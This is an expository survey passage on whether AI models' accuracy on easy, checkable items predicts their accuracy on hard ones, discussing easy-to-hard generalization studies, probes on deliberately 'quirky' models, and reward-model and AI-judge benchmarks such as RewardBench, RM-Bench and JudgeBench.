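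A model can have a consistency score below 100% even when the questions that are harder for people are also harder for the model. Suppose a model gets 92% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and its errors are independent. Its consistency score will be 92%, even though it does worse on the hard questions. Human difficulty would be misleading if models did no better on the easy questions than on the hard ones, or if solving the hard question made success on the easy one less likely. The score of 92.2% is more useful as a warning that a model that solves a hard problem may still fail an easier one, so the easier answer still needs checking.

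These tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are outdated. More recent evidence is mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no errors on the everyday questions that misled other models in Li and colleagues' study, yet it failed some of METR's tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. Different models evidently fail different easy questions, so a laboratory's list of known failures may soon be out of date.

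### How training affects what is easy

How difficult a question is for people depends on things like memory, attention and schooling. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) proposes working out what will be difficult for a language model from the problem it was trained to solve, predicting the next word of text. It considers three influences: the training task, the training text and the design of the network.

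One simple cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A person who can undo a shift of 13 places can undo a shift of 12 with the same procedure and about the same effort. But the shift of 13, known as rot-13, has long been a popular way to hide jokes and plot twists online. Text from the internet will contain many more examples of it, so a model trained on that text may decode rot-13 better than a shift of 12. A model that has learned which words usually follow one another should also produce a common sentence more easily than a string of unrelated words, even if the cipher is the same.

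A laboratory can use this reasoning to choose its easy items. Suppose it tests an AI judge on well-known programming exercises, with thousands of worked solutions online, and then uses the judge on code from a private project. People might rate the two sets of programs as equally difficult, but the judge could still do much worse on the private code, and adding more well-known exercises to the test wouldn't reveal this.

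*Embers of Autoregression* presents such findings as more than criticism, since it is remarkable that language models can decode rot-13 at all if they are statistical systems for predicting words. The weaknesses its approach identifies can also change. Developers now train models further on tasks with checkable answers, which changes the problem the models have to solve and may make some formerly difficult tasks easy.

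### Potemkin understanding

A test of understanding has only a few questions about a concept, and the examiner infers from the answers whether the person understands the rest. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works for people because they misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a test can include questions that people with those misunderstandings would get wrong. They call these keystone questions.

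The median is the middle value when numbers are in order, and people who don't understand it often confuse it with the mean. A teacher can ask for the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90, which is 3, while the mean is 20. A student who answers 3 probably understands the median, because few student misconceptions would lead to that answer.

A model might give the right median for any list that looks like a textbook example but fail when the numbers appear in the middle of a story. No student misunderstands the median in this way, so a teacher has no reason to include a question that would catch it. The model would pass the test, and we would wrongly credit it with understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Potemkin is said to have built. They conclude that a test designed for people is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands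 concepts in the same ways people do.

A correct answer to an easy question can be much weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. Suppose half the people in a group understand a concept. Those who do get a keystone question right 95% of the time, and those who don't get it right 5% of the time. A correct answer then raises the probability that a person understands from 50% to 95%. Now suppose the same figures hold for models, except that those without the understanding get the question right 80% of the time, perhaps because the definition appears so often in their training data. A correct answer then raises the probability that a model understands from 50% to only about 54%.

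Mancoridis and colleagues compared how well models answered keystone questions about concepts with how well they used those concepts. They report that potemkin understanding, in which a model answers the questions correctly but can't use the concept properly, is pervasive. This is a serious problem for benchmarks that borrow human examinations. An examiner can test a law student with a handful of questions because the examiner knows from experience with other students what the answers imply, but a developer who gives a model the same questions doesn't have that experience with models.

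The argument has less force when there is direct evidence about models. A test could predict a model's ability well even if the model's mistakes are nothing like a person's, provided that someone has measured how the test relates to that ability. METR's curves, for example, link human time to the success of AI agents without assuming that the agents go wrong for human reasons. But if our only reason to trust a test is that it works on people, models do have to misunderstand as people do for the test to work on them. How closely the test resembles the job also matters. Defining a concept differs from applying it, so a judge's score on easy comparisons should predict how it handles other comparisons better than its ability to recite the grading criteria does.

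### What people expect of a model

People who see a model answer a few questions form an opinion about what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalization function. They collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks from two benchmarks, of people seeing what a model got right or wrong and then predicting where else it would succeed. People's judgments were consistent enough for a program to learn to predict them.

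The predictions matter because people use a model where they expect it to do well. Vafa and colleagues found that more capable models, such as GPT-4, can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, especially when mistakes are serious. Suppose, for example, that a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses nine, so using a model is worthwhile only if it is right more than 90% of the time. People distrust a weak model and give it only 100 questions. It gets 95 right, for a net gain of 50 points. A stronger model answers some hard questions correctly, so people trust it with 300 others that look easier. It gets 85% of these right, for a net loss of 150 points.

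The stronger model gave 160 more right answers, but it did harm because people assumed that anyone who can answer hard questions can answer easier ones. That assumption is usually reasonable about a person. A developer who sees a reward model correctly rank some difficult mathematical proofs might make the same mistake and not check how it judges short factual answers.

A laboratory could try to correct people's expectations by telling users which tasks a model fails. It could also train the model to fail where people expect it to, which would make errors more predictable but not necessarily rarer. For an unsupervised judge, a predictable 10% error rate may be better than an unpredictable 8%, because the developer can send an expert the items the judge is likely to get wrong.

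### The opposite mistake

We can give a model too much credit because it passes a human test, but we can also give it too little. Millière and Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), warn against assuming that a model is competent only if it solves problems as people do. A model could add numbers by a method that no person would use and still get every sum right. If we said that it couldn't really add because its method isn't human, we would be ignoring how well the method works.

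A related mistake is to treat every failure as a lack of ability. Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A student with a good grasp of French may fail an oral exam in a noisy room. The software around an AI model can similarly affect its performance. METR ran the same 170 tasks on two versions of its testing software, and GPT-4o's 50% horizon was 9.2 minutes on one and 6.0 minutes on the other. METR also attributes the short horizons on computer tasks that depend on reading a screen partly to poor perception, so a model may fail such a task because it can't see which button to press, even if it could predict what pressing the button would do.

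This weakens some conclusions drawn from failures on easy items. If a model defines the median correctly but then gives the wrong median for numbers in a story, it may not understand the median, or it may understand it but have picked the wrong numbers out of the text. We could tell these apart by giving it the same numbers as a plain list, or by asking it to copy out the numbers before it calculates. If either change removes the error, the model had picked the wrong numbers.

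Laboratories that use a model as a judge often don't need to settle whether it really understands the questions, because they only need it to be accurate under the conditions of use. A method unlike a person's is good enough if it works on the hard items, and a misread number produces a wrong verdict however well the model understands statistics. Whether an error comes from poor understanding or a misleading format matters when the laboratory decides what to do about it, because fixing the format takes much less work than training a new model.

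Mancoridis and colleagues warn against assuming that success means the same thing for a model as for a person, and Millière and Rathkopf warn against making the same assumption about failure and method. The remedy in both cases is to study how models themselves succeed and fail.

### Measuring what a question demands

Human time reduces a question's difficulty to a single number. Two questions could each take a person ten minutes, one because it needs advanced chemistry and the other because it requires checking a long table. A model with broad knowledge that overlooks details might get the first right and the second wrong. From human time alone, we would expect the same success rate on both.

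*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Zhou and other researchers, addresses this by rating what each question requires on 18 scales, including attention, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. According to *Scales++* (2025), GPT-4o uses detailed criteria to rate the question from 0 to 5 on each scale. In our example, the chemistry question might score 5 for scientific knowledge and 1 for attention, while the table question might score 0 for scientific knowledge and 4 for attention.

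The researchers then compare these demands with a model's results to build a profile of its abilities. A separate program, called an assessor, learns to predict from the demands whether the model will get a given question right. Zhou and colleagues report that it predicts well for unseen questions, including those from new tasks and benchmarks. Traditional benchmark scores are poor predictors of this, because an average over many questions doesn't show which ones the model will fail.

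A demand level doesn't depend on who took the test, unlike the difficulty parameters of item response theory. It should therefore stay the same when new models are released, though the models' abilities will have to be measured again.

Rating a question doesn't require knowing its answer, which is the main advantage for validation. A laboratory could rate the hard items it can't check and compare them with the items on which it has tested its model. If both sets needed the same levels of reasoning but the hard items needed much more attention to detail, the laboratory would know to add checkable items that also need more attention to detail.

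The assessor learns from the model's successes and failures, so it still needs questions with known answers. If the questions that can't be checked are more demanding than any in the test, the assessor has to extrapolate, as METR's curve does for tasks longer than 30 hours. The ratings also come from a language model, GPT-4o, which may misjudge what a question requires. This is most likely when GPT-4o can't answer the question itself, and few people would be able to correct its rating.

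## What happens when models are trained only on easy items

Answering ten gold items teaches a rater little, so a screening test can only reveal differences in ability that already existed. Developers often go further with models and train them on easy labelled items. InstructGPT's reward model, for instance, learned from comparisons that contractors could make, and the researchers then tested it on more comparisons of the same kind.

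Training a model only on easy items can make its score on easy items weaker evidence of how well it will do on hard ones. Suppose the training raises its accuracy on other easy items from 80% to 95% but leaves its accuracy on hard items at 60%. A developer who predicted the second accuracy from the first, based on models without this training, would overestimate it. An employer who coached every applicant for the qualification test would have a similar problem. Researchers have directly tested whether training on easy items also helps with hard ones, which is called easy-to-hard generalization.

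### The share of the gap recovered

Accuracy on hard items doesn't show by itself what the easy training achieved, because the model might have done just as well without it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, therefore compare three versions of a model on the same hard test items. One version has had no training examples, one has had easy examples and one has had hard examples. They define

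supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

where each word stands for that version's accuracy on the hard items. If the three accuracies are 50% with no examples, 66% with easy ones and 70% with hard ones, easy training has recovered 16 of a possible 20 points, or 80% of the gap.

The share would also be 80% if the accuracies were 10%, 18% and 20%, even though the easy-trained model would get 82% of hard items wrong. The measure helps a developer decide whether to pay for hard labels, but not whether the model is good enough to use. It also becomes unstable when training on hard items barely improves accuracy. If accuracy is 69% with no examples and 70% with hard ones, a chance error of half a point in the easy-trained model's score changes the share by 50 percentage points.

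*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) uses a similar measure with a different floor. In its main experiments, a small model labels the training data for a larger one, and the floor is the small model's own accuracy. If the small model in our example scored 40%, a larger model that reached 66% would have recovered 26 of 30 points, or 87%. But Hase and colleagues use the untrained larger model as the floor, because it could already get 50% without training.

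### School and college questions

Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions: school science (ARC), high school and college science and maths (part of MMLU), trivia that requires combining facts (StrategyQA) and school maths problems (GSM8K). They measured difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, expert ratings, question length, how well smaller models predicted the answers and the number of reasoning steps. In GSM8K, for example, easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones took six to eleven.

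The main results are for Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. "Training" here mostly meant putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, which doesn't change the model's parameters. The researchers also used 160 examples to adjust some of the parameters, or to fit a simple classifier to the model's internal states. Putting examples in the prompt recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap for each of the six human measures of difficulty.

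| Questions | Easy and hard examples | Hard test questions | Gap recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grades 3–5 and grade 8 | 1,588 | 96% | 86% to 106% |
| MMLU | High school and college | 603 | 97% | 38% to 156% |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 and 4–5 reasoning steps | 427 | 72% | −21% to 165% |
| GSM8K | 2–3 and 6–11 reasoning steps | 333 | 79% | 19% to 139% |

Only the ARC estimate is precise, but the gap there is small. Llama-2-70B answered 86% of all ARC questions correctly with no examples and 92% with ten examples of mixed difficulty. For StrategyQA, the data can't rule out that easy examples recovered none of the gap on hard questions. When the test includes questions of every difficulty, the intervals are narrower and the estimates are between 87% and 100%, but these figures partly reflect performance on easy questions.

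Hase and colleagues also tested larger differences in difficulty between training and test questions. Using eighth-grade science questions as examples recovered 74% of the gap on college questions, and using third-grade questions recovered 57%. When they assumed that hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, spending a fixed budget on easy labels usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions than spending it on hard labels. On MMLU, training on easy questions also gave higher accuracy when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

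### Judging harder solutions

These experiments trained models to answer questions, whereas a reward model judges answers. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested judging directly in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, reasoning that checking a solution is often easier than producing one. They used MATH, a collection of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy. They trained reward models on solutions to the easy problems, including some in which people had marked each step as right or wrong, and then had the models judge solutions to problems of every level.

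A language model writes many solutions to each problem, the reward model scores them, and the answer with the highest total score is chosen. This weighted vote beat a simple majority vote, by a larger margin on levels 4 and 5. One test had 500 problems covering all five levels and used a 34-billion-parameter generator that was also trained only on easy problems. A majority vote over 256 solutions got at most 46.0% of the problems right, and the best weighted vote, over 1,024 solutions, got 52.5%.

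Sun and colleagues found a similar benefit in programming. They trained a 34-billion-parameter reward model only on introductory problems, then used it to pick the best of 16 solutions to each harder problem. This raised the share of interview-level problems fully solved from 3.3%, with one solution per problem, to 10.7%. On competition problems, the number fully solved rose from zero to three out of 100.

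To choose among solutions, a reward model only has to compare them. Sun and colleagues mainly measured how much this selection improved results, rather than how accurately the model checked steps. Their results therefore support using an easy-trained reward model to choose among solutions to a hard problem, but they don't show how often it would correctly judge whether a single solution was right.

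The gains were smaller when a 7-billion-parameter generator was trained by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. In the better of two setups, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on levels 4 and 5. The published percentages imply that the test had about 262 hard problems, so the generator solved about three more. Its overall score of 34.0% beat the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all five levels. Results like this led Sun and colleagues to avoid measuring how much of the gap was recovered, since training on easy problems can beat the supposed ceiling.

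The training algorithm also mattered. A model trained with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse solutions, solved 16.0% of the hard problems when it trained only on easy ones. When the researchers added hard problems to the training, scored only by the reward model trained on easy ones, accuracy on hard problems fell to 10.7%. A reward model that helps choose among finished solutions can still give poor results when used for training.

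### Probes trained on easy examples

A developer can also try to read a judgement from a model's internal states instead of its output. A probe is a small classifier that uses these states to predict, for example, whether a statement is true. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested whether probes trained on easy statements still work on hard ones, even when the model's own output is wrong.

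The researchers trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, for instance, a model given "Bob" accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. The researchers made 96 such models from eight language models and 12 tasks. They ranked each task's items by difficulty and called the easiest quarter easy and the hardest quarter hard. For example, they counted an addition problem as harder if the smaller of its two numbers was larger, and a question about a city as harder if the city had fewer people.

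In the main test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on easy items with Alice in the prompt and applied them to hard items with Bob in the prompt. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random true item a higher score than a random false one, where chance is 0.5. The best kind of probe averaged 0.79. Probes trained to predict Bob's wrong answers averaged 0.53, and probes trained on the truth in Alice's contexts averaged 0.87 on hard items, so the easy-trained probe recovered about 75% of the gap between these two scores.

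Results varied widely between tasks around this average. The same kind of probe recovered 92% of the gap for judging the sentiment of reviews but 40% for science questions. For identifying who wrote a book, the floor and the ceiling were both 0.64, so there was almost no gap to recover and the calculated share of −276% means little. In modular addition (arithmetic with remainders), the probe recovered 73% of the gap, but the gap ran only from 0.48 to 0.60, so the probe's AUROC was about 0.57, not much better than chance. AUROC also measures only how well a probe ranks items, and a cutoff for true statements that works on easy items may not work on hard ones.

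### Where easy training stops helping

Burns and colleagues also trained models on easy items with correct labels, and their chess experiment is the clearest case in which this didn't help on hard items. The website Lichess rates each puzzle based on which players solve it. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 1200 has about a 1% chance of solving a puzzle rated 2000. The researchers trained models from the GPT-4 family to find the first move of easy puzzles, usually using 50,000 puzzles. They set the maximum rating for easy puzzles at various values between 800 and 1300, and defined hard puzzles as those rated above 2000.

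The trained models beat the untrained ones on the whole test set, often including puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on the hard puzzles, they did about as well as the untrained models or slightly worse. Their scores on easy items had gone up without any improvement on hard ones, as in our example of the model whose score rose from 80% to 95%.

Kordi and colleagues found a similar limit across a range of subjects. They sorted each of six datasets into ten equal groups by how difficult the questions were for language models. They trained seven models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped less as the difference in difficulty between the training and test groups grew, and sometimes the model did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models trained on the easiest tenth did well on the neighbouring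 groups, but their performance declined quickly from the sixth group onwards.

Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either. In a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles, models trained on the hardest group got worse at the easy puzzles. So a developer who trains a judge only on difficult comparisons can't assume it will handle simple ones.

### Why the studies disagree

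Kordi and colleagues think that earlier studies, including Hase's and Sun's, may have overestimated easy-to-hard generalization. One reason they give is the size of the gap in difficulty between training and test items. Sun and colleagues' easy problems went up to level 3 and their hard ones began at level 4, while Kordi and colleagues could compare the easiest tenth with the hardest. Hase and colleagues' results also got worse when they moved from eighth-grade to third-grade examples, so the studies mostly agree on this.

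People and models disagree about which questions are hard. In Kordi and colleagues' data, most human measures of difficulty had a correlation of less than 0.3 with difficulty for models. One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was among the hardest tenth of questions for models, while a college question about classifying an enzyme was among the easiest tenth. The number of reasoning steps in GSM8K had a stronger correlation with difficulty for models, at 0.49.

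A weak correlation between human and model difficulty makes generalization from easy to hard questions look easier. If the two are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3, and we split the questions into halves by each measure, about 40% of the half that people find easier will be in the half that models find harder. A model trained on the human-easy half therefore trains on many questions that are hard for it. Burns and colleagues raise a related concern about an experiment in which GPT-4 ranked questions by difficulty. Training on the easiest 30% or 50% worked very well, but they warn that noise in the rankings could have improved the result.

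The right measure of difficulty depends on why a laboratory has only easy labels. If people can't label the remaining items, human difficulty is the relevant measure, and the presence of items that are hard for models is an advantage. If the laboratory selects training items because an existing model is confident about them, Kordi and colleagues' results are a better guide. Neither measure shows how the model will do on items too hard for people to label, since these may be far outside the range of difficulty in both studies.

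The two studies also measure generalization differently. Hase and colleagues measure how much of the benefit of hard training a model gets from easy training, while Kordi and colleagues measure the change from the untrained model. If a model scores 60% with no training, 61.5% after easy training and 62% after hard training, it has recovered 75% of the gap, but its gain of 1.5 points would look like almost no generalization. This may explain part of the difference on ARC, where Hase and colleagues report a recovery of 96% and Kordi and colleagues find gains near zero. Kordi and colleagues' models had also already been trained to follow instructions, so a few more examples may have had little left to improve. We can't calculate the gap recovered in their experiments because they left out the results for training and testing on the same group.

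The training method also differs. Kordi and colleagues adjusted all of a model's parameters to imitate correct answers, making five passes through a small group of questions. This can make a model worse for reasons unrelated to difficulty. For example, every model got much worse when trained on the solutions that come with MATH, so they had to use correct solutions written by models instead. Putting ten examples in a prompt is less likely to cause such damage because it doesn't change the parameters.

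Some experiments suggest that the training method affects how well models generalize from easy items to hard ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 simpler planning problems and tested them on more complex ones. Every method except plain imitation of correct answers improved performance on the complex problems, and reinforcement learning worked best. The models in these experiments also had more trouble generalizing to a different representation of a procedure than to a more complex problem in the same representation. A judge could face both changes at once if its easy items are short answers and its hard ones are long programs.

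In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), a model with three billion parameters learned to solve Rubik's Cubes scrambled with a few turns and could then solve some scrambled with four or five. Generalizing to harder puzzles is easier in cases like this because each correct turn leaves an easier cube. Finding a subtle flaw in a legal argument may not break down into easier tasks.

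*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied models that write their own solutions to maths problems and learn from a stronger model's feedback. Models trained only on very easy or only on very hard problems generally did worse than those trained on a mixture. This agrees with Kordi and colleagues' advice to include a range of difficulties, though a laboratory can include only the difficulties for which it has reliable feedback.

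### Drawing out knowledge and teaching new skills

Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model gained in pretraining, when it learned to predict huge amounts of text. Ten easy examples can't teach a model college physics, but they can show it that it should answer a certain kind of question correctly. The model may apply this to hard questions as readily as to easy ones.

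The results on GSM8K fit this explanation. Llama-2-70B solved 4.8% of the problems when told to think step by step and 56.2% when given eight worked examples of mixed difficulty. Eight examples are far too few to teach arithmetic, so the model must have had most of the ability already. Some of the improvement may come from learning how to lay out an answer. Hase and colleagues tested this idea on MMLU and StrategyQA with trivially simple examples in the right format. Accuracy on hard questions still depended on which examples they used, so they concluded that format couldn't be the whole explanation.

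Human raters also benefit from a few examples. A chemist who reads a page of guidelines and three sample ratings can apply them to difficult chemistry questions. A historian won't learn chemistry from the same page, even one who rates every simple answer correctly. An employer can ask whether an applicant has studied chemistry, but a developer often doesn't know what a model learned in pretraining.

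Suppose a language model knows enough to judge 60% of a set of hard comparisons. After training on easy comparisons, it gets 95% of that 60% right and guesses on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 77%. Training on a small number of hard labels might also only elicit what the model already knows, in which case it would give 77% too. Easy training would then have recovered 100% of the gap, even though the model would still be guessing on 40% of the hard comparisons. Its score on easy items wouldn't show this if it knows enough to judge all of them.

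The chess experiment may show what happens when a model lacks the knowledge that hard items require. Hard puzzles often require a player to look several moves ahead, and a model that can't do this won't learn it from puzzles with short solutions. But training on easy puzzles could also have taught the models to prefer obvious moves. Mallen and colleagues, by contrast, had trained their models to give correct answers in Alice's contexts, so in many of the tasks the models already had the knowledge that the probe was meant to find.

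Burns and colleagues describe a related limit on their results, which they call pretraining leakage. GPT-4's pretraining text contains many examples of people doing the tasks in the experiments, which may have made the model's abilities unusually easy to draw out. A model that surpasses people at some task would have had no such examples at its own level. The same concern applies, to a lesser degree, to items that most raters get wrong, because the pretraining text probably contains fewer correct judgements of them and more mistaken ones.

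### The hard answers behind the experiments

These researchers all had the answers to their hard items. They withheld the answers from training to imitate a situation in which nobody knows them, then used them to score the models. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort can label reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems. Mallen and colleagues explain that they couldn't run their experiment on problems that experts struggle with, because they would have had nothing to measure progress against.

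Known answers also helped shape some of the methods. Sun and colleagues chose when to stop reinforcement learning by checking accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels. The correct answers to hard problems therefore influenced which version of the generator they kept, even though the generators never trained on those answers. Burns and colleagues say they compared their main results with the true labels many times while developing their methods, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. A laboratory without labels for hard items couldn't make these choices in the same way and might end up with a worse model.

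The laboratory also could not calculate the gap recovered, since all three accuracies in the formula come from labelled hard items. It could run a smaller version of the experiment on the items it can check. For example, it might sort them into five levels of difficulty, train a reward model on the lowest two and measure its accuracy on each of the others. If accuracy fell from 95% on the second level to 90%, 82% and 70% on the next three, the laboratory would have a reason not to trust the reward model on anything harder. If accuracy stayed at 95% throughout, that would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the chess models also improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they trained on, but the benefit ran out as the puzzles got harder still.

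## Whether accuracy on labelled comparisons makes a reliable judge

Laboratories can usually test a reward model or an AI judge on published collections of comparisons with known answers. The most widely used collection is *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and other people can verify the reason for the choice, such as a bug in the rejected program.

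A reward model scores the two responses separately, and it gets the item right if the chosen response scores higher:

accuracy = (pairs in which r_chosen > r_rejected) / (all pairs)

Accuracy on labelled comparisons depends only on which answer the judge scores higher, not by how much. In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy with one wrong word, so it got that comparison right by a hundredth of a point. It gave 4.66 to a longer sentence with the same mistake, so it got the comparison between that sentence and the correct one wrong.

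An AI judge usually reads both responses at once, and its verdict can depend on which comes first. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found that one, Qwen 3 8B, favoured one position about 69% of the time. It gave almost the same verdicts on repeated tests, so a judge can be consistent and still have this bias. To account for this bias, *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) shows each pair in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as wrong. Under this rule, a judge that guesses separately for each order scores 25%, and one that always picks the first response scores 0%. A reward model that guesses scores 50%, because order doesn't affect its scores, so the rule makes reward models look better than judges of equal skill.

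### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Many early collections of labelled comparisons took the better response from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, which often made the difference obvious. Tan and colleagues instead had GPT-4o answer each difficult question several times, and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This gave 350 pairs in which both responses have the same style and the wrong one may contain a subtle error.

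Liu, Yao and colleagues also took most of their pairs from a single model, but they varied the style. Each response comes in a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with headings and other formatting. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, and the wrong response has it in the hard ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used mostly new prompts from real users and made reward models pick the best of four responses.

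Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model from 2024, has scores on all of these. Its RewardBench score comes from *Think Twice* (2025).

| Test | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.5% | 50% |
| RM-Bench, easy comparisons | 89.0% | 50% |
| RM-Bench, same style | 74.7% | 50% |
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 46.6% | 50% |
| JudgeBench | 62.3% | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | 73.1% | 25% |

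The drop on RewardBench 2 comes partly from the format. A model that judges each comparison correctly 92% of the time would get three in a row right only about 78% of the time if its errors were independent. The format can't explain the drop on RM-Bench, because the easy and hard comparisons use the same responses in different combinations. On hard maths comparisons, the model was right only 28.4% of the time, so elaborate style misled it more often than not.

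Among the 20 reward models with the best overall scores on RM-Bench, those that did better on easy comparisons tended to do worse on hard ones. The correlation in the published figures is about −0.8, or −0.7 without one unusual model. Looking only at the top 20 exaggerates the correlation, since a model with low scores on both wouldn't be among them. But a preference for long, formatted text raises the easy score and lowers the hard one, just as relying on the background did for the animal classifier.

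Current judges do much better, although they still differ. Norman and colleagues tested seven whose RewardBench scores were so close that luck could explain the differences:

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.3% | 95.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.2% | 92.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.7% | 86.4% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 94.4% | 85.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.7% | 83.1% |
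| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 81.2% |

A laboratory couldn't have told from a judge's 94% score on RewardBench alone whether the judge would get one in 20 JudgeBench pairs wrong or almost one in five. Across all 21 judges, however, the two scores correlated at about 0.86. RewardBench was therefore a good screen for this group, which ranged from small models to the strongest available in April 2026, but a poor basis for certifying any one judge.

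The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 96.4% on JudgeBench, so pairs that were hard in 2024 are no longer hard for every model. These scores are somewhat high because Norman and colleagues asked for only one verdict per pair here. GPT-4o got 66.7% from them and 56.6% under Tan and colleagues' stricter rule. Newer pairs could be harder again, especially for the model that wrote the responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8% on a second set that Tan and colleagues built from its own answers. Laboratories may face the same problem when they use a model to judge its own outputs or those of a closely related model.

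### Judging a question the judge can't answer

Some of these differences may depend on whether the judge can answer the question correctly itself. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with full answers, and corrected the answers to 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions and experts marked the responses. Five of those models also judged pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, so the researchers could check whether each judge had answered the same question correctly.

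The table gives the judges' agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance.

| Judge | Answer it could consult | Questions it got right | Questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | An expert's | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Phi-4 | None | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| Phi-4 | Its own | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| Phi-4 | An expert's | 0.91 | 0.75 |

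Giving the models an expert's answer restored most of the agreement, which suggests that the main problem was not knowing the answer. The questions a model gets wrong might also be harder to judge for other reasons, such as long calculations. These models date from 2024. Newer ones can answer more questions, but we can't infer from this how well they judge the questions they still get wrong.

Suppose a judge gets 95% of comparisons right when it can answer the question and 60% when it can't. If it can answer 98% of the easy questions, it will score about 94% on the easy set. If it can answer only 40% of the hard ones, it will score 74% on the hard set. The easy set contains very few questions the judge can't answer, so it gives almost no information about the judge's accuracy on such questions.

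Giving judges reference answers is an effective remedy where somebody has them. Even Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could judge better with an expert's answer than GPT-4o could without one. But the answers must be right. When judges marked single responses or pairs on questions GPT-4o could answer, subtly wrong reference answers reduced their average agreement with experts from 0.46 to 0.21. Of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions, 15 were wrong or had faulty reasoning. For hard items in the strict sense, nobody has an easy way to find out which reference answers are right.

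### When checking is easier than solving

Whether checking an answer is easier than finding it depends on what the answer contains. Anyone can quickly check a completed sudoku, but if the answer to an accounting question is only a figure, a judge usually has to redo the calculation. This may explain why Krumdick and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the common view that checking is easier.

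Showing that an answer is right can take much more work than showing that it's wrong. One failed test is enough to reject a program, while accepting it requires confidence about inputs nobody has tried. A judge that compares two programs can sometimes avoid this work, because it only has to find a serious bug in one of them. But if it finds no bug in either, it may have to rely mostly on style.

Tan and colleagues compared how often models solved the JudgeBench questions with how often they picked the correct response. GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed 64.6% and 64.3%. The subjects differed, though:

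| Model | Maths, solving | Maths, judging | Coding, solving | Coding, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |

The percentages for judging and for writing code have different baselines, because a judge gets some pairs right by guessing, while a guess almost never produces a working program. Judging code was therefore harder for these models than the table suggests. But there were only 42 coding pairs and 56 maths pairs. The earlier success of reward models trained on easier maths problems fits this pattern, but it may not extend to programs or legal arguments.

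Laboratories that use an older model to judge a better one can correct the judge's biases by comparing some of its verdicts with true labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of true labels required by more than half. An evaluation that needs 1,000 expert labels without a judge would still need at least 500 with this one.

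### Accuracy and usefulness in training

A reward model that ranks responses well might still be a poor guide for training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) is an early study of how well accuracy on comparisons predicts the quality of the trained policy, and later studies disagree. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results after training (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Liu, Yao and colleagues found that results after training had a weak positive correlation with RewardBench scores (0.21) and a correlation of 0.55 with RM-Bench scores, but their data came from only four reward models, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

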